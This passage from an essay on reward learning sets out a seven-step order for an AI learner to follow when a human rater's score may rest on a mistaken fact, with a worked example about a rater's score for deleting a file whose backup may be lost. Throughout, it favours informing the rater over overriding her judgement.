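Anthropic's guidance, *Claude's Constitution*, instead describes the values and character that the company wants its models to have. It is written mainly for Claude and is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. The version published in January 2026 reaches a similar conclusion about how to treat people who are mistaken. Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information that a person would probably want, and to point out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the decision of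 the person it is working for. It wants Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving good arguments. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

Both companies therefore prefer informing people to overriding them. Their guidance helps less when the rater has logged off and the learner has to do something with the score she left.

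### An order for choosing

The drawbacks and failures of the options suggest an order in which to consider them. The first step always applies, and each later step applies only if the earlier ones haven't settled the matter.

1. Save the original score, together with a record of what the rater could see when she gave it. Every later step may turn out to be a mistake, and nobody can undo a correction without the number it replaced.

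2. Check that she was rating the right thing. If the form showed her the wrong file, or nobody can tell which file she meant, drop the rating. Apply the same rule to high and low scores, whether or not the learner agrees with them.

3. Ask whether the disputed fact would change her score. If the learner can't say which fact she has wrong, or if she has given the same score in cases where she knew the fact, leave the rating alone.

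4. If someone can settle the fact cheaply, do that. Once a technician has opened the drive, the learner can replace −3.5 with +1 or −4 as its estimate of what the deletion was worth. This is the best case for overriding, because the correction no longer depends on the log or on Ana's memory. She should still get the chance to say that the copy won't do, for instance because it lacks the editing history.

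5. If nobody can settle the fact but she is available, and her answer could change what the agent does, show her the evidence on both sides. Ask how likely she thinks a backup is, why, and what score she would now give. Record her new score as her rating, even if it is −2.75 and the learner expected −0.61. If the learner still disagrees, it can store its own estimate separately.

6. If she isn't available, pool the evidence, provided that an audit of similar disputes shows how much her doubts are worth. Ana's rule then favours approval only if more than 80 per cent of such files turn out to have a backup. Override her completely only if the audit also shows that her doubts add nothing to the log.

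7. If there is no audit, leave the rating alone and limit what the agent can do on the strength of the learner's opinion. It can go on deleting files whose copies it has just opened, and ask about the rest.

The order changes a little with the stakes. For a single unimportant file, the fifth step may not be worth the effort, and the learner can go straight to the sixth. For a policy that will rewrite thousands of ratings, asking a sample of raters is worthwhile even when the audit looks good, because an audit of backups can't show whether people's reactions depend on backups in the way the learner assumes.

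Suppose the provider keeps Ana's backup drive in another city, so nobody can open it today. The learner shows her the log entry from Sunday. She replies that the provider emailed her on Tuesday to say the drive had failed and Sunday's backup was probably lost. She still puts the probability of a copy at 0.1 and gives −3.5. The learner should leave her rating unchanged and lower its own credence, for her file and for every other file whose only copy was on that drive.
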